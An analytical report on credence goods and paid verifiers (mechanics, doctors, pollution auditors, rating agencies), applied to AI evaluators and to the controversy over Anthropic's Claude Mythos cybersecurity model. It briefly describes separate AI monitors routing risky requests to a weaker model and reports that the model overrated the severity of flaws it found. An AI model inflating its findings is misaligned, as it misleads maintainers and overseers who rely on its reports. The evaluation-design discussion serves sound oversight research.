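Kerschbamer, Neururer and Sutter (2016), in *Insurance coverage of customers induces dishonesty of sellers*, measured this reaction in computer repairs. According to Boing Boing's *Electronics repair shops overbill for labor when the customer has insurance* (2016), their testers visited 61 Austrian shops with the same defect, a faulty memory module, and half of them claimed to have insurance. Repairs cost 80% more when the shop knew that an insurer would pay, according to the University of Cologne's *Expensive services for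 insured customers*. Most of the difference came from unnecessary parts and inflated working time. Repair shops surveyed by the researchers mainly explained it by saying that insured customers care less about the cost.

The fault was the same whether or not the tester had insurance, so harder repairs cannot explain the higher bills. Sellers may view a manager who buys AI security with an employer's money much as they view an insured customer.

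Researchers could use visits to dentists to test whether idle sellers overtreat. In *Health Services as Credence Goods*, Gottschalk, Mimra and Waibel (2017) sent a test patient to 180 dentists. The Journalist's Resource reported that he was a man in his twenties with a recent X-ray and a superficial cavity in one tooth. Swiss guidelines recommend brushing such a tooth and checking it again after a year, but 28% of the dentists recommended treatment he did not need. Their recommendations also varied widely.

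Dentists who could offer an early appointment were more likely to recommend needless treatment. Emons's model predicts this for sellers with spare hours, although a dentist may also have spare hours because patients have learned to avoid him. The later version of *Health Services as Credence Goods* also reports that, on standard visits, dentists made fewer needless recommendations when the patient seemed to be of higher social status.

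### Patients who planned to buy their drugs elsewhere

In all these experiments the seller still stood to profit from the remedy. Currie, Lin and Meng (2012), in *Using Audit Studies to Test for Physician Induced Demand*, came close to testing separation directly by removing that profit. They trained 15 students to describe a mild cold to hospital doctors in Beijing, and some of the students said they would buy any drugs elsewhere. The doctor still diagnosed these students and wrote the prescription, but somebody else would earn the money from the sale.

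The doctors had strong financial reasons to prescribe. The Chinese government kept hospital fees low, so hospitals earned over half their revenue from drugs, which they could mark up by 15%. Doctors' bonuses often depended on the revenue they brought in. Drug companies sometimes also paid doctors kickbacks of up to 20% of a prescription's value.

Each student complained of two days of tiredness with slight dizziness, a sore throat and a temperature of 37°C. Official guidelines allow antibiotics only after symptoms and tests have confirmed a bacterial infection, so Currie and colleagues counted any antibiotic as overtreatment. Between October 2011 and January 2012 the students made 300 visits to 60 hospitals, with 60 visits for each of five scripts:

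| What the student did | Visits ending with an antibiotic prescription | Average cost of drugs prescribed (yuan) |
|---|---|---|
| Only described the symptoms | 63% | 105 |
| Also gave the doctor a cheap pen | 50% | 83 |
| Mentioned reading that simple colds do not need antibiotics | 43% | 71 |
| Asked for a prescription to use at a relative's drug store | 12% | 38 |
| Mentioned both the reading and the drug store | 8% | 31 |

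Out of 60 visits, 38 ended with an antibiotic when the doctor could profit and 7 when he could not. When students planned to buy elsewhere, doctors also stopped prescribing the stronger antibiotics that they are supposed to save for more dangerous infections.

Most of the doctors must have known the drugs were unnecessary, because a doctor who believed an antibiotic would help would have prescribed it wherever the patient meant to buy it. The results with the pen also suggest that the doctors were not trying to please patients. When a student offered them a pen, doctors gave more helpful advice and prescribed fewer antibiotics, although the fall in prescriptions was statistically significant only after allowing for differences between the students.

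However, the drug-store script changed more than the doctor's profit. The student said that a sister-in-law worked at the store and could offer a discount. The doctor might have worried that she would notice a bad prescription, or concluded that the patient was short of money. Neither seems likely to explain the whole 52-percentage-point fall, since openly questioning antibiotics reduced prescriptions by only 20 points.

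*Use of standardised patients for healthcare quality research*, a review of audit studies in medicine, reports an even larger effect, a fall from 85% to 14%, for *Addressing antibiotic abuse in China*, the version of the study that Currie and colleagues published in 2014. They conclude in its abstract that financial incentives are the main cause of antibiotic abuse, at least among young and healthy patients like theirs. Doctors might have other reasons to prescribe antibiotics to frail, elderly patients.

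Separation made service worse. Doctors who could not sell the drugs offered less advice, such as to rest or drink more water, and were less polite when the student thanked them. When students received a prescription under the basic script, 32% of doctors explained how to take the drugs and 5% mentioned side effects. No doctor did either for students who planned to buy elsewhere. The doctors may have expected the pharmacist to do it, but they could not know that the pharmacist would.

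The students mentioned the drug store only after the doctor had examined them, so the experiment shows what doctors prescribe once they have done the diagnostic work. It doesn't show whether doctors would examine patients less carefully if they knew from the start that they would earn nothing from the treatment, which is the danger raised by models of costly diagnosis.

The students were also too healthy to reveal undertreatment. A doctor who lost interest in a patient with a cold could get the treatment right by prescribing less, but the same loss of interest could be dangerous for a patient with pneumonia. In the laboratory, undertreatment did rise when a separate physician prescribed for free.

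Lu (2014), in *Insurance coverage and agency problems in doctor prescriptions*, used invented patients who did need drugs. In the summer of 2010 she and an assistant visited top-rated hospitals in Beijing and asked doctors about an absent relative, which is common practice in China. One invented relative had high blood sugar, high blood pressure and raised triglycerides, a type of blood fat. He needed drugs for the first two problems, but guidelines advised against drugs for triglycerides at his level. The other was taking a drug that did not control his high blood pressure well enough. Lu varied whether the relative had government insurance and whether he would buy the drugs at the hospital or near his home.

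| Patient | Place of purchase | Prescribed the needless triglyceride drug | Monthly cost of drugs for diabetes and blood pressure (yuan) | Number of those drugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insured | Doctor's hospital | 64% | 425 | 2.5 |
| Insured | Elsewhere | 28% | 325 | 2.2 |
| Uninsured | Doctor's hospital | 40% | 299 | 2.2 |
| Uninsured | Elsewhere | 40% | 307 | 2.2 |

Doctors prescribed more to insured patients only when they could profit from it. If they had been giving better drugs to people who could afford them, insurance should have made a difference wherever the patient bought the drugs. There is also no sign that doctors without a profit motive withheld necessary drugs, because they prescribed about as many as doctors who could profit from an uninsured patient. This is some reassurance, though Lu concedes that a count of drugs is a crude measure of good treatment.

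The two Beijing studies found different results for uninsured patients. Removing the profit made no difference to them in Lu's study, whereas the students with colds, who were also uninsured, received far fewer antibiotics. Lu argues that a doctor who wants to sell drugs to an uninsured patient has to keep the bill affordable, or the patient may not buy them. This probably restrains the doctor more when the bill is about 300 yuan every month than when it is a single payment of 105 yuan for a cold. The difference may also be partly due to chance, since each triglyceride figure comes from only 25 visits.

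Currie and colleagues had doubts about an earlier version of Lu's study. It used only two testers, one of them Lu herself, and they sometimes visited the same doctor within a week. Without those visits, the results were no longer statistically significant.

More than a quarter of the doctors in Lu's study prescribed the triglyceride drug even when they could not profit from it, and separation would not correct their mistake. *Do financial or prosocial incentives reduce over-treatment?* (Lagarde and Blaauw, 2020), a preliminary draft, found much more of this kind of overtreatment in an experiment with doctors around Johannesburg. These doctors charge a flat fee for the consultation and any drugs they hand out, so expensive drugs reduce their profits. Even so, 71% of the actors who visited them with symptoms of viral bronchitis, and accepted whatever drugs they were given, received an antibiotic.

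Other actors visited the same doctors and asked for a prescription to take to a pharmacy, so the doctor would no longer pay for the drugs. Treatment then cost nearly 90% more. The doctors chose costlier drugs and more often added unsuitable ones such as steroids, though they did not prescribe antibiotics less often.

Separation raised costs in Johannesburg and lowered them in Beijing because doctors in the two cities had opposite incentives. A developer that pays for safeguards on its own model is more like the Johannesburg doctors, since it saves money by choosing a cheap remedy. If a separate evaluator diagnosed the risks, we should expect safeguards to become more expensive. The extra money might be wasted, as it was for patients with bronchitis, or it might pay for protection the developer had left out.

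### Countries that took the profit out of prescribing

An experiment can remove one doctor's profit from prescribing for ten minutes, but a permanent government reform gives doctors and hospitals time to look for other income.

Japanese doctors have traditionally sold many of the drugs they prescribe. Currie and colleagues report that a 2007 study by Toshiaki Iizuka found that doctors' profit margins influenced which drugs they prescribed. Iizuka compared drugs with different margins, so the study does not show what happens after a reform. Lu adds that such data make it hard to separate the doctor's choice from the patient's requests.

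Taiwan began to separate prescribing from dispensing in 1997, but a clinic could keep selling drugs if it employed an on-site pharmacist. Many clinics hired one, so the nominally separate expert worked for the clinic that profited from the sale. Yiing-Jenq Chou and colleagues found that drug spending fell at clinics without their own pharmacist but not at clinics with one, and that total spending per visit did not fall.

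South Korea introduced a stricter separation in 2000. Doctors went on strike over the lost income, and the government raised their fees. Doctors prescribed fewer antibiotics for viral infections after the reform, but most patients with these infections still received them. The higher fees may have been worth paying to remove a bad incentive, but they made separation more expensive than it had appeared.

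China let hospitals keep their pharmacies but removed the profit margin on drugs. According to *The effect of a mystery shopper scheme on prescribing behavior*, the health ministry separated doctors' pay from drug sales in 2010 and the next year set a target that fewer than 20% of hospitals' outpatient prescriptions include antibiotics. The government also let public hospitals charge more for other services to replace the lost income. Antibiotic use fell in large hospitals, where a national campaign was also restricting it, but stayed high in rural and primary care. Most of the rules did not apply to private clinics, which often charge no consultation fee and depend on drug sales for their income.

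The reform also left out traditional Chinese medicines, on which hospitals could still earn 15% or more. In one rural trial, doctors prescribed them to 80% of children with infections of the nose and throat. *Long-term outcomes of an educational intervention to reduce antibiotic prescribing* gives this margin as one possible reason, along with parents' requests for something to relieve the symptoms. The exemption gave doctors a reason to replace income from antibiotics with income from traditional medicines, but there is no proof that they did, because the trial did not find a clear rise in other drugs as antibiotic prescribing fell.

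Researchers disagree about how well the Chinese reforms worked. The mystery-shopper paper describes them as not proven effective. *Weighing patient attributes in antibiotic prescribing for upper respiratory tract infections*, a study of doctors in Hubei province, credits China with great progress and argues that pressure from patients has replaced profit as the main cause of overprescribing. Currie and colleagues had found little sign of such pressure in Beijing, where doctors prescribed fewer antibiotics when they were trying to please patients. Both findings could be right, since the Beijing visits took place in much larger hospitals and before most of the reforms were in full effect.

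The Beijing experiment also removed more of the doctor's profit than the reform did. A patient who buys elsewhere deprives the doctor of both the hospital's margin and any kickback from the drug company, while abolishing the margin leaves any kickback in place. A rule that stopped AI evaluators from selling safeguards would have a similar gap if evaluators could still take referral fees from safeguard vendors or sell the same clients advice on how to pass the next evaluation.

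Separation can also make patients' care worse. In Afendulis and Kessler's study, heart patients sometimes did better, though at higher cost, when the same provider diagnosed and treated them. A cardiologist who finds a blocked artery learns things that are useful for opening it but hard to put into a referral letter. AI safeguards vary in how much they depend on such knowledge. An outside company can supply a filter on requests, but retraining a model to remove a dangerous ability requires the people who built it.

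### Why missed problems are harder to find

The experiments and the reforms both provide evidence that profit leads to overtreatment. In Beijing, doctors prescribed far fewer needless drugs to the same kind of patient when they could not profit, so profit was clearly a cause. The reforms show that the effect is smaller when sellers have years to adapt and the rules leave them other ways to earn. Both provide much less evidence about undertreatment.

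One reason is that needless treatment leaves a record. An insurer can count prescriptions and a driver can read the repair bill, but a fault that the mechanic missed does not appear on the bill. When drug spending falls after a reform, a health ministry cannot tell from the total whether doctors stopped prescribing useless antibiotics or necessary ones.

Researchers also find it much easier to send out a healthy patient than a sick one. The dentists' patient needed no treatment, and neither the Beijing students nor the Johannesburg actors needed an antibiotic, so these studies could not have caught anyone withholding necessary treatment. To find undertreatment, researchers have to present a real problem or convincing evidence of one. Schneider could do this with a car. The review of medical audit studies describes actors who played patients with drug-resistant tuberculosis, half of whom carried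 a positive laboratory report. *Use of standardised patients for healthcare quality research* also concludes that financial incentives seem to affect whether doctors prescribe needless antibiotics more than whether they manage a case correctly. Removing the profit from prescribing may therefore do little for patients whose doctor has missed the disease.

Serious problems are often rare, so random inspections find few missed cases. Suppose that 50 out of 1,000 patients have a serious illness, that doctors miss half of these cases, and that they needlessly treat 20% of the other 950 patients. Then 25 patients are undertreated and 190 are overtreated. An inspector who re-examines 100 patients at random will find about 19 needless treatments but only two or three missed illnesses. An inspector who looks only at patients who received treatment, as an insurer checking bills would, will find none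 of the 25 missed illnesses. But if researchers send in 100 trained patients who convincingly present the serious illness, the doctors will miss it in about 50 of them.

The same method could test firms that sell AI security. A client could submit one system with a known serious weakness and another with only a trivial one, and see whether the firm recommends the right protection for each. The method is much harder to use on a developer that assesses its own model, because no customer brings the model in and the developer knows where it came from. Somebody with access to the company would have to give its testers a model with a dangerous ability they did not know about and see whether they found it.

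## Inspectors, auditors and rating agencies paid by those they check

Separating diagnosis from treatment stops an expert from profiting from the remedy, but somebody still has to choose and pay the expert. A patient who pays for an independent diagnosis wants the truth, whereas a factory that pays for a compulsory pollution audit usually wants a report it can safely show the regulator. If the factory also chooses the auditor, it may replace an honest one with someone more lenient. A developer that hires an outside firm to evaluate its model may be more like the factory than the patient.

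### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court of the Indian state of Gujarat set up a system of yearly audits for factories likely to pollute heavily. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year to measure air and water pollution. Audit teams needed scientific qualifications and had to renew their certificates every two years, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. Auditors who filed inaccurate reports could lose their certificates.

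*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) estimated that a proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees. Plants reported paying 24,000 on average, so many auditors were probably not taking all the readings. The regulator thought the reports too unreliable to use. Industry went to court to abolish the audits, arguing that the regulator never followed them up.

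Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different system on 473 plants, mostly textile factories, around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They put 233 plants, chosen at random, under new rules for 2009 and 2010 and left the other 240 to hire their own auditors. The new rules had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
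- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched these back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Late in the second year, the colleges also made surprise visits to plants that had hired their own auditors. The table compares the two groups using approximate figures calculated from the paper's estimates.

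| | Readings within the legal limit, according to auditors | According to back-checks | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plants that hired their own auditor | 85% | 56% | 29 points |
| Plants under the new rules | 67% | 62% | 5 points |

The new rules therefore cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Under the old rules, auditors also seem to have made up some readings. For particulates, the fine solids in boiler smoke, auditors hired by the plants put 73% of readings just below the limit, but only 19% of back-checks fell in that range. A reading just below the limit passes without looking suspiciously clean. Some false reporting continued under the new rules, with 39% of auditors' particulate readings in this range, compared with 14% of back-checks.

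Some audit firms worked under both systems at once. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report that a reading was within the limit when the researchers had assigned it to the plant than when the plant had hired it, so the difference cannot be explained by better auditors joining the new system. The firms knew how to measure pollution accurately and did so when they had a financial incentive.

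About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured the plants' emissions and found that pollution was on average 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules. Water pollution fell by 0.30 standard deviations, but the 0.05 fall in air pollution could easily have been chance. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, from J-PAL, the economists' research network, describes a 28% reduction in air and water pollutants, which overstates the certainty of the air result. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group also enlarge the average effect. Capping the most extreme readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

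The share of readings within the limit hardly changed, because the dirtiest plants made most of the reductions and many still exceeded the limit. This fits how the regulator punished violations. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where it was less than one and a half times the limit. Honest reports changed plants' behaviour mainly where a bad report was likely to bring a serious penalty. An honest AI evaluation may likewise change little if a developer faces no consequences when its model does badly.

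The experiment cannot show how much each of the four rules contributed, because every plant under the new system got all of them. It had too few plants to test each rule separately. Some of the rules would probably fail alone. Auditors could take higher pay without doing more work if nobody checked them. Back-checks would achieve less if plants could still choose auditors known for leniency. Random assignment would do little good if the fee didn't cover the cost of taking readings.

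There is some evidence about the separate effects. When pay for accuracy began, reported pollution at plants under the new rules rose by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the comparison group. This suggests that the bonus helped, although other changes at the start of the second year might have contributed. The bonus cannot explain the whole improvement, because these auditors were already reporting more pollution in the first year. There is also tentative evidence that, at plants outside the new system, auditors became more accurate after a back-check at one of the plants they audited there.

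Duflo and colleagues estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and produced benefits of $7,300, though they call these numbers far from definitive. They also warn that the colleges might eventually collude with the auditors. According to J-PAL, Gujarat began assigning auditors at random across the state in 2015. India's 2025 national rules also require random assignment and bar auditors from projects on which they have consulted, according to Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance*.

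### Garages that test exhaust fumes

California garages that both tested exhaust emissions and repaired cars failed too few cars, even though they could earn money by repairing those that failed. *How Do Consumers Motivate Experts?* (Hubbard, 2001) summarises Hubbard's earlier finding that private inspectors failed about 20% of cars, compared with about 40% in roadside inspections by state officials, after allowing for differences between the cars. The exception was newer cars inspected at dealerships, where a warranty covered the repairs, presumably because owners minded failing less when somebody else paid.

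Drivers care whether their brakes work, but from an emissions test they mostly want the certificate, because a car with dirty exhaust runs well enough and other people breathe the fumes. Hubbard found that customers were 30% more likely to return to a garage that had passed their car than to one that had failed it. In the long run, failing one more car a month cost a garage an average of $47 a month in profit on inspections alone.

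*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) explains why this loyalty can be worth more to a garage than a repair. In New York, an owner who had spent $450 on repairs could get a one-year exemption if the car still failed. But servicing and repairing a 2006 Jeep cost over $2,200 a year, and garages typically kept about half of such bills after direct costs.

Bennett and colleagues studied 28 million vehicle tests at 11,423 New York stations between 2007 and 2010. The state fixed the price of a test, so stations could not compete by charging less. Each additional rival within 0.2 miles raised the pass rate by 0.07 percentage points. Because only 7% of cars failed, that is about one more pass for every 100 cars that should have failed. Earlier studies estimated that stations in various places wrongly passed 20% to 50% of the cars that should have failed, so nearby competition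 is only a small part of the problem.

Dense neighbourhoods differ from quiet ones in many ways, but several further results point to competition as the cause:

- Stations that tested only their own organisation's vehicles, such as those of police departments and utilities, did not become more lenient when they had neighbours.
- Competition had almost no effect on the results of luxury cars, whose owners were less likely to switch stations.
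- New stations, which badly needed customers, responded more strongly to nearby rivals than established ones did.
- The effect appeared in cars from 1996 to 2000, whose computerised test was easier to cheat, but almost disappeared in newer cars.

Stations testing their own fleets passed fewer cars than comparable public stations. Self-assessment may therefore not always be the most lenient arrangement, although the fleet vehicles may have been in worse condition. A police department testing its own vehicles also gains less from passing a high-emission van than an AI developer might gain from releasing a model.

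Better regulation does not necessarily stop competition from making inspectors more lenient. Sweden designed its vehicle inspection market to discourage rule-breaking, but *Competition Makes Inspectors More Lenient* (Habte and Holm, 2022) still found this effect in data from 22.5 million tests. *A Case for Smog-Check Monopolies* (Barahona, Montero and Skorin, 2026) argues from theory and Chilean evidence that the solution is to give each local market to a single inspector. It finds that this substantially and permanently reduces emissions without worsening service. Firms can still compete for the right to run each market.

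These studies suggest that an AI evaluation firm selling safeguards may not always exaggerate danger. A client worried about its own security may buy more safeguards after an alarming report. But a client that needs a favourable report for a regulator may switch to another firm, which would then also get any future safeguard sales. The same firm could therefore exaggerate the danger to the first client and reassure the second.

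### Who pays for a credit rating

Credit rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay its bonds. Investors once paid for these ratings, but Moody's began charging the companies and governments that issue bonds in 1970, and Standard & Poor's followed in July 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) uses the four-year gap to compare the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds.

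Before S&P's switch, Moody's ratings were higher. Afterwards S&P's ratings rose by about a fifth of a rating category on average, and the difference disappeared. They rose only for bonds where S&P had more to gain, because the issuer was likely to pay high fees or particularly wanted a better rating. The higher ratings reduced interest costs by about $51,000 a year in 1974 money.

Higher ratings are not necessarily less accurate. Issuers may give more private information to an agency they have hired, and there is some evidence that agencies became relatively better at predicting defaults after they started charging issuers. The 1974 switch is therefore stronger evidence that the payer influences ratings than that investors were worse off.

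Issuers can also choose among agencies, which is known as rating shopping. It inflates published ratings even if every agency is honest. Suppose three agencies are each equally likely to rate a bond correctly, one step too high or one step too low, and their errors are independent. An issuer that sees all three ratings and publishes only the best one gets a rating that is too high 70% of the time and too low only 4% of the time. An AI developer could produce the same bias by commissioning several honest evaluations and publishing only the most reassuring one. Preventing this would require the developer to disclose every evaluation it commissioned or let somebody else choose the evaluator.

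Shopping also tempts agencies to inflate their ratings. Bennett and colleagues cite a 2011 study by Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn, who found that ratings rose and became less informative after a third agency entered the market. In 2008 New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, reached an agreement with the agencies that required issuers to pay for ratings in advance. An agency paid in advance does not lose the whole fee if the issuer dislikes the rating, but the issuer can still go elsewhere next time.

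Having investors pay for ratings again would not remove every conflict, because an investor who already owns a bond wants it rated highly. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) describes research in which investor clients' positions biased participants' ratings, though less so when the rated company had more sophisticated investors. Lucas (2023), in *Getting Rid of Issuer Pay Will Not Improve Credit Ratings*, accepts that shopping inflates ratings but argues that removing this incentive would not be enough to make them more accurate. An agency with no reason to please issuers may still lack a reason to work hard, as models of costly diagnosis predict.

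### Auditors who also sell consulting

Companies also pay the accountants who audit their books, and by 2000 many auditors earned large sums from the same clients for other work. Arthur Andersen earned $25 million that year for auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million for consulting and other services. After Enron collapsed in an accounting scandal, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002.

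The act bars auditors from selling many services to companies they audit, including bookkeeping, valuations, internal auditing and the design of financial information systems. They may still give tax advice if the audit committee of the client's board approves. That committee, not the managers, also appoints the auditor. A new oversight body decides who may audit public companies, investigates auditors and can fine them. Duflo and colleagues note that three former heads of the US financial regulator supported making companies change auditors regularly, but Congress did not require it.

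Around the time of the act, researchers disagreed about whether consulting fees made audits worse. In 2002 Richard Frankel, Marilyn Johnson and Karen Nelson found that companies paying their auditors more for other services made larger unexplained accounting adjustments and more often narrowly met earnings forecasts, both signs of managing reported profits. The next year, Hollis Ashbaugh, Ryan LaFond and Brian Mayhew found that the link with accounting adjustments depended on how researchers measured the adjustments.

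Other researchers looked at more direct signs of a bad audit. Mark DeFond, K. Raghunandan and K. R. Subramanyam found in 2002 that auditors with higher consulting fees were no less willing to warn that a struggling client might fail. In 2004 William Kinney, Zoe-Vonna Palmrose and Susan Scholz studied companies that later had to correct their accounts. They found no clear link between corrections and fees for internal auditing or designing financial systems, both of which the act had banned. Companies that bought tax services from their auditor made fewer corrections, perhaps because the auditor learned more about the business from the tax work. Companies that paid their auditor more for miscellaneous services made more corrections.

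These results do not show that consulting is harmless. Companies that buy a lot of it may differ in other ways, and a company corrects its accounts only if somebody finds the error. Andersen also earned $25 million in audit fees from Enron, so it might have been reluctant to upset its client even without the consulting. A ban on other services does not remove an auditor's dependence on audit fees.

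Evidence from a wider range of inspections further supports the ban. Harvard Business School's *The Integrity of Private Third-Party Compliance Monitoring* summarises a review by Jodi Short and Michael Toffel that covers financial auditors, government programmes and factory working conditions. The review found that monitors were more lenient when they could sell the client other services, had a long relationship with the client or faced more competition.

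### Which design features have evidence behind them

The ratings below are judgements about how well the evidence shows that each feature makes verifiers less lenient. Few of the studies tested whether the feature also stops verifiers from exaggerating.

| Design feature | Strength of evidence | Reason for the rating |
|---|---|---|
| Independent selection, central payment and back-checks together | Strong | A randomised experiment measured both reports and real pollution, though in one state for two years |
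| Somebody other than the checked party selects the verifier | Fairly strong | Emissions tests in several countries also link leniency to customers' freedom to switch |
| Somebody other than the checked party pays | Moderate | S&P's ratings rose when issuers began to pay, but accuracy may not have suffered |
| Another expert re-checks a random sample | Moderate | This was part of the Gujarat package, and evidence of its separate effect is tentative |
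| Pay depends on accuracy | Moderate | Reports changed when bonuses began, but the researchers did not randomise the bonuses separately |
| The test is hard to manipulate | Moderate | Competition had little effect in New York on cars with the stricter test |
| The verifier may not sell the client other services | Mixed | The wider review supports a ban, but studies of consulting fees disagree |
| Qualifications, time limits and the threat of losing a certificate, without other reforms | Weak | Gujarat had all three while false reporting was common |

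The strongest evidence therefore supports taking the choice of evaluator away from the developer. There is less direct evidence for barring evaluators from selling safeguards, and an evaluator that sells none may still depend on the developer for its next contract. A tax on all large developers could pay for evaluations without letting any of them choose the evaluator. Evaluators could be assigned at random, but only if there are several competent firms. If only two or three can test a frontier model, each will evaluate the same developers repeatedly and may hope for other work from them.

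Random assignment every year could also waste what evaluators have learned. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where an auditor needs time to learn a client's books, and an AI evaluator may need months to learn how to draw out a model's abilities. A fixed term of several years would preserve more of this knowledge, provided that the developer could not dismiss the evaluator early or decide whether to renew the contract.

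Back-checks would need the most adaptation. In Gujarat, auditors and colleges measured the same pollutants at the same places with the same equipment, so a large difference was good evidence of a false or careless reading. Two honest AI evaluators may get different results because one is better at drawing out a model's abilities. Paying both to agree could reward them for using the same weak method. It would be safer to reward an evaluator for finding a dangerous ability that others can reproduce, and for correct results on planted test cases like those suggested earlier for AI security firms.

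## Warnings issued alongside a security product: Claude Mythos and its critics

In April 2026 Anthropic warned that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was dangerously good at hacking, and offered it to selected organisations as a defence. The head of OpenAI, among others, accused Anthropic of marketing by fear. If developers exaggerate the dangers they sell protection against, as the credence-goods models predict, this is the kind of case where they are likely to do so.

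### From restricted model to public product

The news got out early because of a badly configured website. According to Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*, a leaked blog post predicted a wave of models that could exploit flaws far faster than defenders could respond.

On April 7 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview together with a programme for using it defensively. According to the company's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. A 27-year-old flaw in the operating system OpenBSD let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting to that machine. Eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and more than 40 other organisations received access at the launch.

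Nolan (2026) wrote in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* that Anthropic initially considered the model too dangerous to release. Anthropic itself made a narrower statement, that it did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available but hoped to offer models of the same class widely once it had better safeguards. Anthropic therefore paired its warning with the prospect of a later product, but gave no date.

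The partners paid little at first because Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits. It also gave $4 million to open-source security organisations. Once the credits ran out, the price would be $25 per million tokens (small chunks of text) that the model read and $125 per million that it wrote. A scan that read 2 million tokens and wrote 200,000 would cost $75.

On May 22 Anthropic published an update, also headed *Project Glasswing*, which said that no company, including Anthropic, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such models. Eighteen days later it released one of these models, Claude Fable 5, to the public and described its safeguards as robust enough for general use. Fable is the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which replaced Mythos Preview for the selected organisations, but separate AI systems monitor Fable's traffic and pass risky requests to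 a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Both versions cost $10 and $50 per million tokens, so the same scan would now cost $30.

Anthropic has kept the two versions separate since then. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that in September the company released Fable 5.1 to everyone and Mythos 5.1 only to vetted partners. In October Anthropic opened three levels of access that security professionals can apply for.

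### The charge of fear-based marketing

Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos* reported that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made the accusation on the Core Memory podcast. He compared Anthropic's approach to telling people about a bomb and then selling them a bomb shelter.

Altman's company, OpenAI, was already promoting a rival cybersecurity model in April, according to CSO Online's *Behind the Mythos hype, Glasswing has just one confirmed CVE* (2026), and has since launched GPT-6 Cyber. Altman therefore stood to gain if customers decided that Mythos was nothing special, but that does not make his criticism wrong.

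Anthropic's May update explained why the company was restricting the model, without mentioning Altman. Anthropic said that other developers would soon have equally capable models, and that if one of them released such a model without strong safeguards, almost anyone could exploit flawed software cheaply. Defenders therefore needed a head start, as they do in Landolt and colleagues' model.

Other critics were more divided. The security expert Bruce Schneier called the project "a fantastic PR move" in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*. The technology analyst Ben Thompson wrote in Stratechery's *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower* that he sympathised with people who saw scaremongering but could also believe the cautious release was justified. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, argued that a warning can be both alarmist and a form of advertising. A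 company hoping for a trillion-dollar stock market listing benefits if investors think its technology is immensely powerful.

Altman's comparison leaves open whether the danger was real, whether Anthropic profited from announcing it, and whether customers got more protection than they needed. A company can profit from warning of a real danger, just as a garage can profit from replacing worn-out brakes.

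### Was the danger real?

The best evidence comes from the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body with no security product to sell. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated multi-stage cyberattacks. But this is Anthropic's summary of the institute's work, and a simulated network may be easier to break into than a real one.

Many of the flaws that Claude Mythos Preview found were real. The maintainers of OpenBSD, the video software FFmpeg and the Linux kernel fixed the three flaws that Anthropic described in April. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities that it found in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with the older Claude Opus 4.6.

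Mythos Preview overstated the severity of many of the flaws it found. By May, outside security firms and Anthropic had checked 1,752 open-source flaws that the model rated high or critical. They confirmed 91% as real but only 62% as high or critical. Anthropic accordingly reduced its estimate of serious flaws from 6,202 to nearly 3,900. Patrick Garrity's *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026) reports that, among flaws with both ratings available in September, Claude had rated 91.5% high or critical, while maintainers had rated 51.3% that way.

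This diagnosis is exaggerated, but not clearly on purpose. Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, suspects that Anthropic gave the model poor instructions for judging severity. Anthropic also publishes the ratings from Claude, the outside firms and the maintainers side by side, which suggests it isn't trying to hide the difference.

By November, Garrity had found 442 publicly catalogued flaws whose discovery was attributable to Anthropic, and attackers had exploited two of them. In VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), he offers this as a reason to doubt the danger. We would expect a low number if the warning was exaggerated, but also if the head start worked, since attackers have fewer chances to exploit a flaw that defenders find and fix first.

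Schneier also denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws. If he is right, the danger is no smaller, because attackers could use those other models. But there would be less reason to restrict Mythos or pay extra for it.

### What the count of fixes measures

Garrity's November review is the most detailed criticism of Project Glasswing. It uses the public ledger in which Anthropic lists flaws it has reported, or plans to report, to open-source maintainers. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) gives Garrity's breakdown, including 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more reported to maintainers. The table compares this breakdown with Garrity's September review and Anthropic's separate dashboard.

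| | September | November |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by Claude models | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Reported but not marked fixed in the ledger | 2,096 | 4,866 |
| Marked fixed in the ledger | 202 | 217 |
| Patched, according to the dashboard | 421 | 629 |
| Withdrawn | 245 | 419 |
| Marked as duplicates | 2 | 1,654 |

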